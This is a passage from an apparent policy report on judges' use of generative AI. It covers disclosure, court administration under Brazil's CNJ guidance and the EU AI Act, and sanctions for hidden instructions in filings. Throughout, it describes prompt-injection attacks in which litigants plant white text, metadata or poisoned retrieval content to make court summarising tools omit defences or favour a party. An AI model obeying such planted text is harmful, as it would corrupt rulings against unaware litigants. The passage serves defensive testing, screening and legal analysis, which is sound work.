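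New York's courts adopted a broader policy. The seven-page interim policy took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025). It applies to all judges and court employees and covers both personal and state-owned devices, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *New York Courts Adopt First-Ever Policy on Artificial Intelligence*.

Whether AI may be used in a federal judge's chambers depends largely on the judge. Thomsen, in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, reports that roughly a third of the judges in the Northwestern survey allow it, while nearly a quarter have no official policy. Two litigants in the same courthouse could therefore have their filings handled under opposite rules without knowing it. Judges can consult the guidelines in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Grossman, Rodriguez and colleagues,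 2025), but these represent only the views of the five judges and one professor who wrote them.

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) has prepared guidelines on generative AI in the administration of justice, which Prince, in *AI and the evolving risks to justice*, dates to December 2025. The guidelines are not binding law. Their central aims include transparency, traceability and human oversight, and they also cover the state's liability for damage caused by generative AI. This usefully supplements rules that hold the judge responsible for everything, because a judge may have no way of knowing that the court bought a faulty tool.

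More European advice may follow from the Consultative Council of European Judges, which in March 2026 compiled national answers to a questionnaire for an opinion on AI in judicial decision-making (CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026)).

The High Court of Gujarat, in western India, is stricter. According to Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*, its policy prohibits the use of AI to draft orders or decide sentences, but allows research and "support in drafting". The policy's effect depends largely on how the court separates drafting from support. The article notes that even asking AI to improve the language of a judgment can change its substance. A tool might change "the witness may have seen the car" to "the witness saw the car" to make the sentence clearer, which would also make the finding stronger.

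A ban is also hard to enforce if staff have easy access to chatbots and no approved alternative. The Association of European Administrative Judges' *Ljubljana Statement on AI* (2025) warns that "Shadow AI", meaning uncontrolled use, could emerge if judges wait and see. A strict ban could have the same effect, because people who break it have a reason to hide their use. The intern in Judge Neals's chambers used ChatGPT even though Neals had forbidden it.

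### When help becomes a decision

Under the English position statement, quoted by Legal Cheek, AI must not determine the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". This principle keeps the judge responsible for each ruling, so a judge who signs a ruling containing an invented citation cannot blame the software. But Legal Cheek also reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, Birss's predecessor, thinks the public will probably come to accept decisions made by AI.

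The principle is easy to apply when a judge asks a chatbot who should win, but much harder when the judge asks for a summary. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, usefully distinguishes AI that generates content from AI that influences it, for instance by affecting which content the writer selects or how the writer evaluates it.

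The council's review did not cover judges, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes, but the distinction fits their work well. Suppose the judge in the roofing case reads the slanted summary and then writes the whole ruling by hand. The AI has generated none of the ruling, but its summary has left out the defence that should have decided the case.

Brazil's risk classes do not address this kind of influence. The resolution classes a task as low-risk even when it prepares for a high-risk one, such as weighing evidence. A summary of the evidence can therefore be low-risk even though the judge will rely on it for that weighing. This spares ordinary tools heavy controls, but it assumes that influence begins only when somebody draws a conclusion.

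Under the resolution, using AI to draft the supporting text for a ruling is low-risk if the judge supervises it, finalises it and gives the instructions, especially on the merits. A tool that reaches its own conclusion about how the law applies to the facts is high-risk. In the invented tenancy case, the assistant wrote that the landlord "must therefore return the deposit". This would be supporting text if the judge had decided the point and told the assistant to write it, but a legal conclusion if the assistant had worked it out. The wording would be the same either way, so a reader would need to see the instructions to tell which happened.

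The English principle may be stricter than the Brazilian rule. Judge Rodriguez in Texas sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, which seems compatible with the Brazilian rule as long as he gives the instructions on the merits. A judge in England who chose the result and had a model generate the reasons might still be letting it displace judicial reasoning.

Birss's own use of AI is well within the limit. In 2023 he used ChatGPT for part of a judgment, and said he already knew the answer to the task he gave it and "could recognise an answer as being acceptable". According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, he now uploads finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) describes a similar use, in which AI suggests how to anonymise a judgment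 the judge has already prepared. These later uses give a litigant little chance to manipulate the tool, since it works from the judge's text instead of the parties' filings.

Whether the judge can recognise a good answer is a sensible test for a passage on familiar law. It fails for a summary of a file the judge hasn't read, because the judge cannot tell what is missing. The English duty to read the underlying documents addresses this problem, but it uses up much of the time that a summary saves. The guidance does not specify whether a judge must read every exhibit, which would be unrealistic in a case with thousands of pages. The duty should at least cover the main filings from each side.

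Whether the judge decides before the AI drafts is a clearer boundary than the type of document. AI is assisting if the judge has already read the main filings, decided each disputed issue and told the tool what to write. If the tool supplies the answer to a disputed issue, it is taking part in the decision, even if the judge later approves it. A court could check which happened by comparing the judge's instructions with the draft.

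Courts with very heavy caseloads could not work this way in every case, but in the other cases they should not describe the AI's role as mere assistance just because a judge signed the decision.

### What would the parties gain from being told?

Parties can contest many of AI's mistakes without knowing that the court used it, although supporters of disclosure argue that they need to know. Reporters found the invented case in Mississippi without being told that a clerk had used AI. Brook, too, would see from the ruling that the court had ignored its limitation defence.

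Disclosure would help Brook find out why, because a notice that AI had summarised the filings would give Brook's lawyer a reason to examine Alder's motion for hidden text. Disclosure is therefore more useful for detecting manipulation than for detecting errors.

Parties would gain more from seeing the AI's summary before the ruling than from a notice at the end of it. Brook's lawyer could spot the missing defence in a minute, and the judge could correct it while the case was still open. California judges already let parties respond to tentative rulings. A notice in the final ruling comes too late for such a correction and does not show what the AI left out.

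The Brazilian resolution is inconsistent on this point. It makes "contestability" a principle, defined as the possibility of questioning and reviewing AI results. But it lets judges decide whether to mention AI in a ruling, and parties cannot question an AI summary they don't know about.

The second argument for disclosure is that trust depends on openness. The English judiciary publishes its guidance online to promote "transparency, open justice and public confidence". Brazil's resolution also promises that people will know when courts use AI, where applicable, but adds that this must not harm the efficiency or credibility of proceedings and decisions. That condition suggests a fear that openness could reduce trust in a particular ruling. Both effects are plausible, since a litigant may respect a ruling less after learning that AI helped to write it, but may lose far more respect for the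 court after discovering that it hid the fact.

Fairness between judges and litigants is a better argument because it does not depend on guessing public opinion. The English guidance tells judges they may ask a litigant without a lawyer about apparent chatbot use, including what checks the litigant made, but the litigant has no matching right to ask about the judge's use.

The Civil Justice Council's proposals for people other than judges make disclosure depend on a person's role. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Experts would have to declare any such use of AI so that others could test their evidence. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their written arguments, because they are already responsible for what they file.

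A judge is like the lawyer in that anyone can read and criticise the reasons given. But a judge is also like the expert, because readers can't see how the material behind a ruling was chosen, and an AI summary affects that choice. This supports disclosure when AI has selected or analysed what the judge read, but not when it has only corrected the spelling.

### The reasons for keeping quiet

Judges do not disclose which paragraphs their clerks wrote, and the English guidance treats AI similarly, saying that judges need not generally describe preparatory work. This is a reasonable argument against a notice in every ruling. But the public knows that clerks exist and broadly what they do, so the comparison also supports publishing a general description of the AI tools and their tasks. The parties also have an interest in knowing when software has read their opponent's documents, because a hidden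 line in a filing could instruct the software but not a clerk.

The confidentiality of deliberation is a good reason to keep some information about a judge's use of AI private. A judge's prompts can reveal a provisional view that the judge later abandoned. If parties could read the prompts, they would argue about that view instead of the ruling, and judges might stop using the tool to test their ideas. Disclosing that a named tool summarised the filings raises none of these problems. A neutral summary also reveals much less about the judge's thinking than a conversation with the tool about who should win, so a court could share the summary and keep the conversation private.

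Opponents also fear that notices would invite pointless appeals. Nobody knows how often that would happen. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice drafted 261,117 decisions with the help of STJ Logos up to June 2026. If each had carried a notice, and one in a hundred had been challenged for that reason alone, the court would have received about 2,600 extra challenges over roughly 17 months, a modest increase for a court that received 508,666 cases in 2025. If one in five had been challenged, it would have received more than 52,000. A court can limit the problem by requiring the losing party to identify an actual error or sign of manipulation, not just the use of AI.

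Optional disclosure is worse than mandatory disclosure or no disclosure at all. When judges can choose whether to disclose, as in Brazil, a ruling that does not mention AI may still have been written largely by a model. Judges who disclose their use of AI also attract challenges that they would avoid by staying silent, so over time judges could learn not to disclose it.

The remaining objection is that manipulators can learn from disclosure what to target. Brazil's resolution requires electronic case systems to list the AI models in use, and their versions, on the main interface. Lawyers use these systems too, and a party that knows which version of an open-weight model a court uses can test an attack on its own copy.

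Secrecy would help less than this suggests, because the instructions in Connecticut and Parauapebas did not depend on knowing the court's model, and attacks developed on one model often work on another. Still, exact version numbers are far more useful to an attacker than to an ordinary litigant. A court could publish each tool's name and tasks but give the version only to auditors and to bodies such as the bar association, which the resolution already entitles to see audit reports.

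Openness about AI use might also prevent some attempts at manipulation. Matthew Elliott, who hid instructions in his Connecticut motion, claimed he did it to find out whether software was reading his filings. A public statement that the court did not use AI on filings would have answered his question, or at least taken away his excuse.

### Between silence and a label on every ruling

Courts can start by publishing what they use. Brazil's resolution requires the CNJ to keep a public, plain-language list of AI applications in the courts, with each one's risk class, and to review it at least once a year. England's court service, HMCTS (2026), has published a graphic listing transcription, case summarisation, search and anonymisation as uses it is exploring. This is much less informative, because litigants cannot tell from it whether a tool will read the documents in their case.

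A good list would state, for each court, which tools read parties' filings, what they produce and who checks the result. It takes little effort to compile and reveals nothing about any judge's deliberations. It would also give lawyers a reason to check their opponents' files for hidden text in courts where such text could cause harm.

In individual cases, a court could notify the parties only when the judge relies on an AI summary of their filings or uses an AI draft of the reasons. Spelling checks, transcription and anonymisation would not require notice. Where possible, the court should send the notice before the ruling, with any summary attached, especially if there will be no hearing. Sharing summaries would take time, and parties would sometimes argue about emphasis. A short deadline and a rule that parties may point out only errors and omissions would limit both problems.

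These measures do not cover cases where a party finds hidden text only after the ruling. Someone must then establish whether the court's AI read the file and what the AI wrote. Brazil's resolution requires the court's system to record automatically when generative AI helps draft a ruling, even if the ruling does not mention it. An appeal court or an independent auditor could examine that record without showing the parties the judge's prompts.

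The record needs enough detail to be useful. To protect privacy, the same resolution requires AI systems that courts buy to include an option not to store prompt history, or to delete it. If a court used this option and kept only a note that AI was involved, it could tell Brook that software had helped with the ruling, but not whether Alder's hidden line had reached the software.

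## What must court administrators put in place?

An appeal court can find out whether a hidden line of text reached a court's AI only if the system kept a record at the time. A judge usually can't arrange that alone, and can't rewrite the supplier's contract or test the software before launch, so these tasks fall to the institution that buys, builds and runs the system.

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) gives the fullest list of such tasks in its June 2026 technical note, which also contains the screening methods described earlier. The tasks range from registering a system to investigating an incident, and most are recommendations.

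### What binds Brazilian courts

The CNJ's full council approved the note unanimously on 9 June. The decision, published as *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), orders that the note be sent to the courts and leaves any binding rules for later. Ignoring the recommendations does not in itself break any rule.

CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615* (2025), which created the risk classes, sets out the binding duties. Each court must assess the risk of an AI tool, preferably during testing or, for a low-risk tool, when it first goes into internal use. High-risk tools must undergo regular audits and continuous monitoring. The national AI committee can reclassify a tool and order an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights.

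Most summarising tools are low-risk under the resolution, so regular audits are not required for them. But the CNJ's note recommends starting with generative tools that read outside documents, including those that only summarise. It also recommends that courts consider a tool's exposure to manipulation within the existing risk classes, not on a separate scale.

The committee could adopt a short binding rule requiring any tool that reads parties' filings, whatever its risk class, to pass a manipulation test and keep a log. This would fit the problem better than reclassifying every summarising tool as high-risk, which would burden ordinary tools with duties designed for tools that weigh evidence.

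### Registering and buying a system

Brazil's courts have a national platform, Sinapses, for storing, testing, distributing and auditing AI models. In November 2025, the CNJ also sent state, federal and labour courts a circular that gave them ten days to list their AI projects (CNJ, 2025). Such a list depends on what each court chooses to report, and it soon goes out of date.

The CNJ now recommends a permanent inventory in Sinapses with at least 15 fields for each system. Some fields describe the system's exposure, such as whether it reads outside documents, uses OCR, searches a retrieval store or handles sealed data. Others cover its defences, including output filters, audit trails and separation of suspect text. One field records past adversarial tests, which use inputs designed to make the system fail.

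If researchers found a flaw in a particular model, the CNJ could use this inventory to warn every court that runs it. Such warnings matter most for shared platforms, where a weakness in one court's system can affect others. But the CNJ can learn little about whether output filters work from a box ticked "yes". The date and result of the last test would be more useful, as long as courts don't fear punishment for reporting a bad result.

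The CNJ also recommends that new contracts require suppliers, at minimum, to build in the screening and output controls described earlier, keep logs, document the system's architecture and have an incident plan. Courts would adapt existing contracts gradually, according to risk, to avoid interrupting essential services. Experimental tools could have lighter requirements, but would still need basic safeguards whenever they process real case data.

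This list omits a duty for the supplier to warn the court before replacing the model. A supplier could pass every test in March and switch to a cheaper model in April, and the test results would no longer apply to the product in use. The contract should require advance notice of changes and give the court time to repeat its tests. It should also allow the court to run its own tests on the product and publish the results.

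### Testing the whole process

The CNJ says adversarial tests should cover both the model and the way the software prepares documents. Testers would feed the system petitions, PDFs and images with hidden text, misleading metadata, active links and words that OCR is likely to misread. They would also plant malicious content in the retrieval store. At each stage, they would check whether the software kept the formatting, separated the suspect text and recorded where each passage came from.

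If a court plants Alder's hidden line in a closed case and still gets a fair summary, there are two possible explanations. Either the software removed the line before the text reached the model, or the model received the line and did not follow it, but may follow it next time. A tester can tell which happened only by checking the text the model received.

The CNJ warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security. A court would need 59 test runs to have a 95% chance of noticing an instruction that works one time in 20. The court should also vary the wording and placement of the instruction, because a supplier can easily fix a single known example without fixing the underlying weakness.

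Rondônia's state court published its technical note (TJRO, 2025) on 19 November 2025, before manipulation was first punished and almost six months before the Parauapebas ruling. According to Rondônia Dinâmica, the note provides for detailed logs, forensic examination of suspect documents, and vulnerability tests before the court approves a system. A local court can therefore adopt the main controls without waiting for a national programme.

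### Preserving the evidence

When someone suspects manipulation, the court should first preserve the evidence. The CNJ recommends keeping the original document and a hash of the relevant passages (a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text). The court should also keep the model's version and settings, the version of the court's own instructions, the full input and output, the user's identity and any alerts. Folhapress calls this record a kind of "black box".

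With these records, the court can repeat the request under the same conditions. In the roofing case, an investigator could run it 50 times with Alder's white line and 50 times without it. If 40 summaries omitted Brook's limitation defence with the line and two omitted it without the line, that would be strong evidence that the line affected the tool. If 20 summaries in each group omitted the defence, the tool would be unreliable even without manipulation.

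A court can repeat a logged request only if it still has access to the model version that handled it, so the log is much less useful if the supplier has withdrawn that version. A court that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy, while a court that rents a commercial model needs a contract that preserves access for as long as a party can challenge the ruling.

The log may contain sealed evidence and a judge's tentative thoughts, so the court should encrypt it, allow access only for specific investigations, and record everyone who opens it.

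Brazilian courts have specialist teams for cybersecurity incidents under a 2021 CNJ resolution, and the CNJ recommends using the same procedures when an incident threatens a court AI system. In England and Wales, a judge who accidentally discloses confidential information should contact the leadership judge and the Judicial Office, and report any disclosure of personal details as a data incident, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Judicial guidance on AI*. Judges need an equally clear contact for reporting a suspicious summary, even when no data has leaked.

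### Telling the parties what the court found

The CNJ recommends that a court place a certificate in the case file when its AI system detects hidden instructions. The certificate could identify the document, the kind of hidden content, the time of detection, what the system did with the passage, and the versions of the model and the court's instructions. The CNJ leaves any punishment to the judge.

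The certificate lets the opponent respond to the attempt, which an undisclosed technical fix would not. But the recommendation covers only content that an AI system detects. It should also apply when a judge, a clerk or the opposing lawyer finds the text, as happened in Connecticut and Ibirité.

A person should read the flagged passage first, because many flags may be false alarms. The certificate should not accuse anyone of writing the passage. The version numbers belong in the restricted log because they could help an attacker.

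### Training and the order of work

The CNJ says judges, staff and technical teams should receive training before they use AI and regularly afterwards. The training should cover signs of manipulated output and the procedure for reporting it. A useful exercise would give participants a fluent summary that omits one decisive argument and ask them to find that argument in the filings.

The CNJ divides the technical measures into three levels:

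| Level | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Initial | Record the system's purpose and data sources; state whether it reads outside documents; human supervision, logs, rules for sealed data and basic output controls |
| Recommended | Safe extraction, separation of suspect text, labels for untrusted documents, structured answers linked to evidence |
| Advanced | Attacks by a test team, tests that adapt to the system's responses, checks on the retrieval store, measures of robustness and periodic adversarial audits |

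Phasing the work is sensible because, as the CNJ warns, demanding everything at once could strain budgets and produce merely formal compliance. But adversarial testing appears only at the third level, so a court could install safe extraction at the second level and never discover that it misses text behind an image. A simple test with planted documents costs little and belongs at the first level, while tests of more elaborate attacks can wait.

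### What courts have done since June 2026

Proseg-IA, the planned national security programme, would coordinate much of this work. It would include a survey of vulnerabilities, an audit protocol, contract guidelines, incident response and talks with the legal profession. The CNJ endorsed the programme in June and suggested running the harder parts through Justiça [+Segura], a cybersecurity project with the United Nations Development Programme. A CNJ circular has since sent the note to courts for information and possible action, but no act formally creating Proseg-IA appears to have followed.

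Individual courts have moved faster. In Acre, a judge who assists the state court's president brought the Minas Gerais warning and the TRF5 security protocol to the court's advisory centre, and the court considered them (TJAC, 2026). The court in Paraíba adopted new safeguards on 21 July, according to PB Agora's *Prompt Injection* (2026).

On 20 May, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) ordered a police inquiry and decided to record attempts to manipulate its AI in case files, three weeks before the CNJ recommended certificates for this purpose. The court's president said that its drafting assistant, STJ Logos, had "specific commands" that stop such attempts, according to Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026). These commands sound at least partly like a defensive prompt, which can't guarantee that manipulation will fail.

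GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026) reports that a group of lawyers from Brasília visited four of the court's judges that week, bringing 11 criminal cases, already decided by the court, in which they had found signs of hidden instructions. The court's assurance may be correct, but anyone verifying it for these cases would need to know what Logos read and wrote in each.

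STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026) records a preliminary analysis of detection on 3 June. According to the commission's later minutes, by 12 August the court was using its own AI machines for the work and had completed 32 training classes for judges' chambers.

*STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported in November that the court had scanned almost six million filings under an initiative called Confiança Digital ("digital trust"). The software flagged 116 filings, and people confirmed hidden commands in 40 of them. That is about one confirmed case per 150,000 filings, far fewer than the one in 1,000 used in the earlier illustration of false alarms.

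The figure is a minimum. At PhantomLint's measured false-alarm rate, a scan of six million filings would have produced about 5,500 false alarms, while the STJ's scan produced at most 76. The STJ's method must therefore be much more selective or have an extra filtering step, and a selective search can miss unusual attempts. The true rate among recent filings could also be higher if the scan included many filings from before courts used AI. The STJ could measure how much the scan misses by planting new examples in a copy of the archive and counting how many the scan finds.

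### England, New Jersey and California

England and Wales centralise decisions to adopt AI tools. Under the October position statement, a steering group that includes the lead judge for AI will be "the sole route for oversight" of development, pilots and deployment, Legal Cheek reports. People can also raise concerns with the group. A single group can require the same tests everywhere and quickly withdraw a faulty tool. But if it misses a weakness, it can approve the flawed tool for every court at once, so it needs outside testers.

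New Jersey's courts instead built their own tool on a publicly available language model and put it inside the judiciary's protected network, where only authenticated court users can open it. According to Law360, the courts offer training to every user and worked with the state bar association on guidance from early on. The tool still processes whatever the parties file, as England's approved tools do.

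California leaves more to individual courts. Its Judicial Council required the 58 superior courts, the state's trial courts, to adopt policies on generative AI. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that the mandate did not address training. The courts in Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara counties made training compulsory anyway. The Los Angeles court, which is testing a drafting tool, offers training, but its rules do not include it.

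A requirement to have a policy is easy to enforce because the council can check whether each court has one, but it gives little protection if a court copies a template and never tests its software. Of the three approaches, England's offers the best chance of consistent testing because no tool can be used without the group's approval. California could get much of the same benefit by testing products centrally and letting each court choose among those that pass.

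### The EU's rules for court AI

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act imposes binding duties on both the suppliers of court AI and the courts that use it. Point 8 of Annex III classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to a set of facts. This includes a drafting assistant that proposes legal reasoning, but not purely administrative tools such as software that anonymises judgments.

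It is less clear whether tools that summarise cases count as high-risk. Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. A slanted summary can determine the result of a case, but a supplier could still argue that summarising is preparatory. The supplier must document its reasons for claiming the exemption, and a court can ask for that document before buying.

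Three of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems bear directly on manipulation. Article 12 requires that these systems can record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and reject its output. Article 15 requires resilience against third parties who try to alter a system's output by exploiting its weaknesses. A litigant who hides an instruction in a filing fits that description, although the Act does not specify how many such attempts a system must resist.

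The supplier has most of the design duties. The court, as the user, must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many lawsuits, because a party may discover hidden text long after the first ruling. A court that builds its own assistant takes on both sets of duties.

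These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, European courts can adopt drafting assistants without these particular safeguards. Courts would do better to write the safeguards into their contracts now, because a system without usable logs may be expensive to rebuild.

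### Suppliers, confidentiality and the executive

Building a tool reduces a court's dependence on suppliers but rarely ends it. Brazil's Supreme Court developed its system, MarIA, with companies it had invited through a public call, according to Itabira Online. New Jersey's in-house tool still relies on an outside supplier's model. If the supplier raises its price, withdraws the model or goes bankrupt, the court may lose the tool and the means to investigate old incidents. The contract should let the court take its logs, prompts and test results to a new supplier in a usable format.

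A supplier may also sell the same product to law firms, and lawyers could then test a brief on something close to the court's own assistant. Brazil's national AI committee has studied whether to share court tools with lawyers, according to the CNJ agenda from November 2025. Sharing would help lawyers who cannot afford a commercial product, but it would also let dishonest lawyers test many versions of a hidden instruction. A court that shares its tool should keep its own instructions and retrieval store separate, and look for accounts that repeatedly submit small variations of one filing.

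Government control creates a different problem, because the government is a party in many cases. Whoever runs a judge's AI assistant may be able to change its standing instructions, choose which precedents it retrieves or read what the judge asked. HMCTS, which runs the courts of England and Wales, is an agency of the Ministry of Justice. This arrangement is a good reason for judges to control the instructions and logs even when the ministry pays for the servers, though it is not evidence of interference.

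Article 74 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this danger by forbidding the authorities that supervise high-risk systems from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity. Judges also need protection from their own administrations. If a court president could read every prompt, a junior judge might avoid asking the AI about an argument the president dislikes. The person who approves access to the log should therefore have no role in promotions or discipline.

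### A minimum for a small court

Many courts have nobody who could run an adversarial audit. Katherine Forrest, a retired American judge, told Law360 that courts often lack money for vetted tools or dedicated technical staff. Judge Rodriguez counts 94 separate IT departments in the federal system, all working out the same questions. CIJMG, the Minas Gerais judges' centre, calls a judge's own conduct the most effective barrier against manipulation. It may be the only one a small court has, but even a careful judge cannot see what software has extracted from a file.

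A small court could start with seven controls. The last column shows an incident that tested each one, or revealed the need for it:

| Control | What a small court can do | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Keep a written list of permitted tools and what each may read | Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT despite an oral ban |
| Screening | Check each filing for hidden text before uploading it | In Parauapebas and at Brazil's Supreme Court, software flagged the text |
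| Reading the filings | Read each side's main documents without AI | In Connecticut, a person noticed gaps on the page |
| Checking the draft | Verify every authority, fact and answer to an argument | Judge Wingate's order named people who were not parties |
| Planted tests | Try a shared set of manipulated files twice a year | Outside researchers found the flaw in vLex's assistant |
| Records | Save the original file, prompt, output, date and tool version | Lawyers reported 11 decided matters at the STJ |
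| Reporting | Name one person to contact and certify confirmed findings | In Ibirité, the opposing bank's lawyers found the text |

Screening is the hardest of these to do without technical staff. A simple method is to turn the pages into images and run OCR on them, so that the drafting tool receives roughly what a reader can see. This should remove white text and metadata, but poor scans will introduce errors, and an instruction in ordinary type will remain. Clerks should not upload sealed filings to a free public scanner, since that could leak their contents.

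A larger court or national body should prepare the planted tests, because one good set can serve hundreds of courts. The National Center for State Courts already offers judges a free training module, and Rodriguez helped found a judges-only group that had about 350 members by June. Either could distribute the test files and replace them regularly so that suppliers cannot prepare for known examples.

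Software and attentive readers have both found hidden text in the incidents, which is reasonable evidence that screening and reading can work. The evidence for record-keeping is weaker, because no reported case has tested whether a court's records can establish what its AI did with an instruction. A small court can still start saving its files and AI outputs immediately, at almost no cost, while it waits for better screening software.

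## What should follow for the person who tried, and for the ruling?

Punishing an attempt at manipulation and correcting a ruling require different proof. A court must establish what a person did and intended before punishing them, even if no AI followed the hidden instruction. Whether the ruling should stand depends on how the judge reached it, which the court must establish even if nobody knows who hid the instruction. It may therefore be right to fine a lawyer but keep a sound ruling, or to order a new ruling without fining anyone.

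### Why Connecticut punished an attempt that failed

When Judge Spader dealt with Matthew Elliott's hidden text, no rule mentioned such conduct. *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) explains that Connecticut's rule on generative AI, introduced in June 2026, only requires people to verify an AI tool's output before they file it. Elliott had tampered with what a tool would read. Spader therefore relied on older duties and powers, which Bush and Gray list as the good-faith certification required of people who file, the duty of candour, and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

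Spader reasoned that a filing addresses both the court and the opponent, who must be able to trust that what they see is what the filer wrote. A hidden instruction adds a second message that the opponent cannot answer, so he compared it to a private communication with the judge. According to 404 Media, he also asked readers to imagine a party arranging for an automated agent to secretly contact a juror during a trial.

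Neither comparison fits the facts perfectly, because Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy and nobody received the secret message. He answered that a concealed falsehood is improper "even when the person it was meant to deceive happens never to read it", as quoted in Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. There is also a practical reason to punish attempts, because a court that had to prove an instruction worked would need to know what the AI would have written without it, and the most skilful manipulators would be the hardest to punish.

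Spader called the loss of electronic filing "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct", according to EDRM. Elliott can still pursue his case, but he has to file on paper, and white text disappears when a page is printed. Spader suggested that the first instruction alone might have warranted a "no harm, no foul" response, but Elliott had hidden more text after a warning. Courts make allowances for people without legal training, but Spader wrote that this leniency "stops at the misuse of the process itself".

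Other courts may find this penalty less useful. A court that accepts only electronic filings cannot impose it, and Bush and Gray point out that it would not work at the US Patent and Trademark Office, which charges extra for paper. A printed page can also contain a visible instruction, which would reach the AI if the court scanned the page. And trips to the clerk's office are unlikely to deter a lawyer with a large claim.

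### The Brazilian grounds

Brazilian courts have mostly imposed fines. CIJMG, the judges' centre in Minas Gerais, sets out three legal grounds for action, and Sagin gives the penalties:

| Ground | What the law covers | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-faith litigation (Code of Civil Procedure, articles 80 and 81) | Altering the truth of the facts, using a case for an illegal aim, acting recklessly | Fine of up to 10% of the value of the claim, plus the opponent's losses and legal fees |
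| Affront to the dignity of justice (article 77 of the same code) | Failing to state the facts truthfully, obstructing court decisions, illegally changing the state of the thing in dispute | Fine of up to 20% of the value of the claim |
| Procedural fraud (Penal Code, article 347) | Artificially changing the state of a place, thing or person during a case to mislead a judge or expert | Three months to two years in detention, plus a fine |

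A hidden command fits the description "using a case for an illegal aim" well, but fits "altering the truth of the facts" less well. In the invented roofing case, Alder's hidden line contains no factual claim, only an instruction to the AI to leave out Brook's limitation defence. CIJMG reasons that such a line corrupts the information the AI will process.

The judge in Parauapebas relied on article 77, and so did Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court when he fined a lawyer R$5,000 on 30 September 2026. CIJMG compares this ground to contempt of court. It treats the act as a wrong against the court as well as the opponent, so the judge does not have to show that the opponent lost anything.

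According to CIJMG, a judge must warn the person before imposing the fine. CIJMG suggests an order that asks whether the filing contains a hidden prompt and explains the possible consequences. The warning requirement fits poorly here, because a warning can stop someone who is about to disobey an order, but a hidden prompt is already in the file. The question is still worth asking because it lets the person explain before the judge reaches a conclusion.

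Procedural fraud (article 347) is the hardest ground to apply. CIJMG argues that a person who inserts hidden commands artificially changes a document to mislead the judge. But a petition that contained the line from the start was never changed. The Parauapebas line was in the petition that opened the case, so arguably no case was pending when the lawyers wrote it, and it referred to a task that the opponent's lawyer would do. Sagin calls the use of article 347 controversial. The offense would fit better if someone planted hidden text in evidence during a case.

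The fines vary widely. Estado de Minas reports a fine of two minimum wages in a Supreme Court case over white text asking AI to grant an appeal. A São Paulo labour court fined two lawyers ten minimum wages for hiding an instruction to draft a judgment dismissing the claim. The Parauapebas fine was much larger, about R$84,250, because the judge set it as a percentage of a large claim.

A percentage fine makes sense because people have more to gain from manipulating a large case. But it may still deter too little if courts rarely catch anyone. If they caught one attempt in 20, the expected fine in Parauapebas would have been about R$4,200. An instruction that raised the chance of winning the whole claim by one percentage point would have been worth about R$8,400 to the client. The lawyers would have received only a share of that, so the fine might have deterred them, but not if they expected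 the instruction to improve their chances by several points.

### Should the lawyer or the client pay?

Article 77 normally exempts lawyers from its fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. The Parauapebas judge did not apply the exemption. He reasoned that it protects lawyers' independence when they represent a client, which does not include sabotaging the court.

Other Brazilian courts have fined the client. In September, a panel of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) fined a municipality 10% of the value of the claim because an appeal signed by its attorney contained a hidden command, according to Estado de Minas. Courts have also fined clients whose lawyers were careless. Maringá Manchete's *TRT-3 aplica multa após advogado citar súmula inexistente gerada por Inteligência Artificial* reports that one labour court upheld a R$1,200 fine against a worker whose lawyer had cited a nonexistent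 precedent, apparently invented by AI. Novo Momento's *Justiça aplica multa por má-fé em uso de IA* describes a worker who had to pay 5% of the value of her claim because her lawyer made the same kind of mistake. The judge held that a party is always responsible for what her lawyer files.

Under these rulings, one worker can pay for a lawyer's negligence while another pays nothing for a lawyer's fraud. The Parauapebas judge's approach is fairer to individuals, because clients, like judges, cannot see white text. A municipality is different because it employs its attorneys and can supervise them. An innocent client should still not keep an advantage gained through manipulation, but the court can remove it by correcting the ruling instead of fining the client.

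Moraes also ordered the lawyer's client to comply at once with a non-prosecution agreement he had signed, according to a longer version of the news agency's story, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026). That order may simply have followed from the state of the criminal case. A judge who makes such an order while penalizing a lawyer should explain why, so that the client doesn't appear to be punished for the hidden text.

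### Which defences should work?

**If no AI was in use,** that does not excuse the attempt, but it can justify a smaller penalty. Sagin reports that the Parauapebas judge set the fine at half the legal maximum partly because the hidden command had caused no harm. According to *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026), the judge still wanted the fine to have an educational effect.

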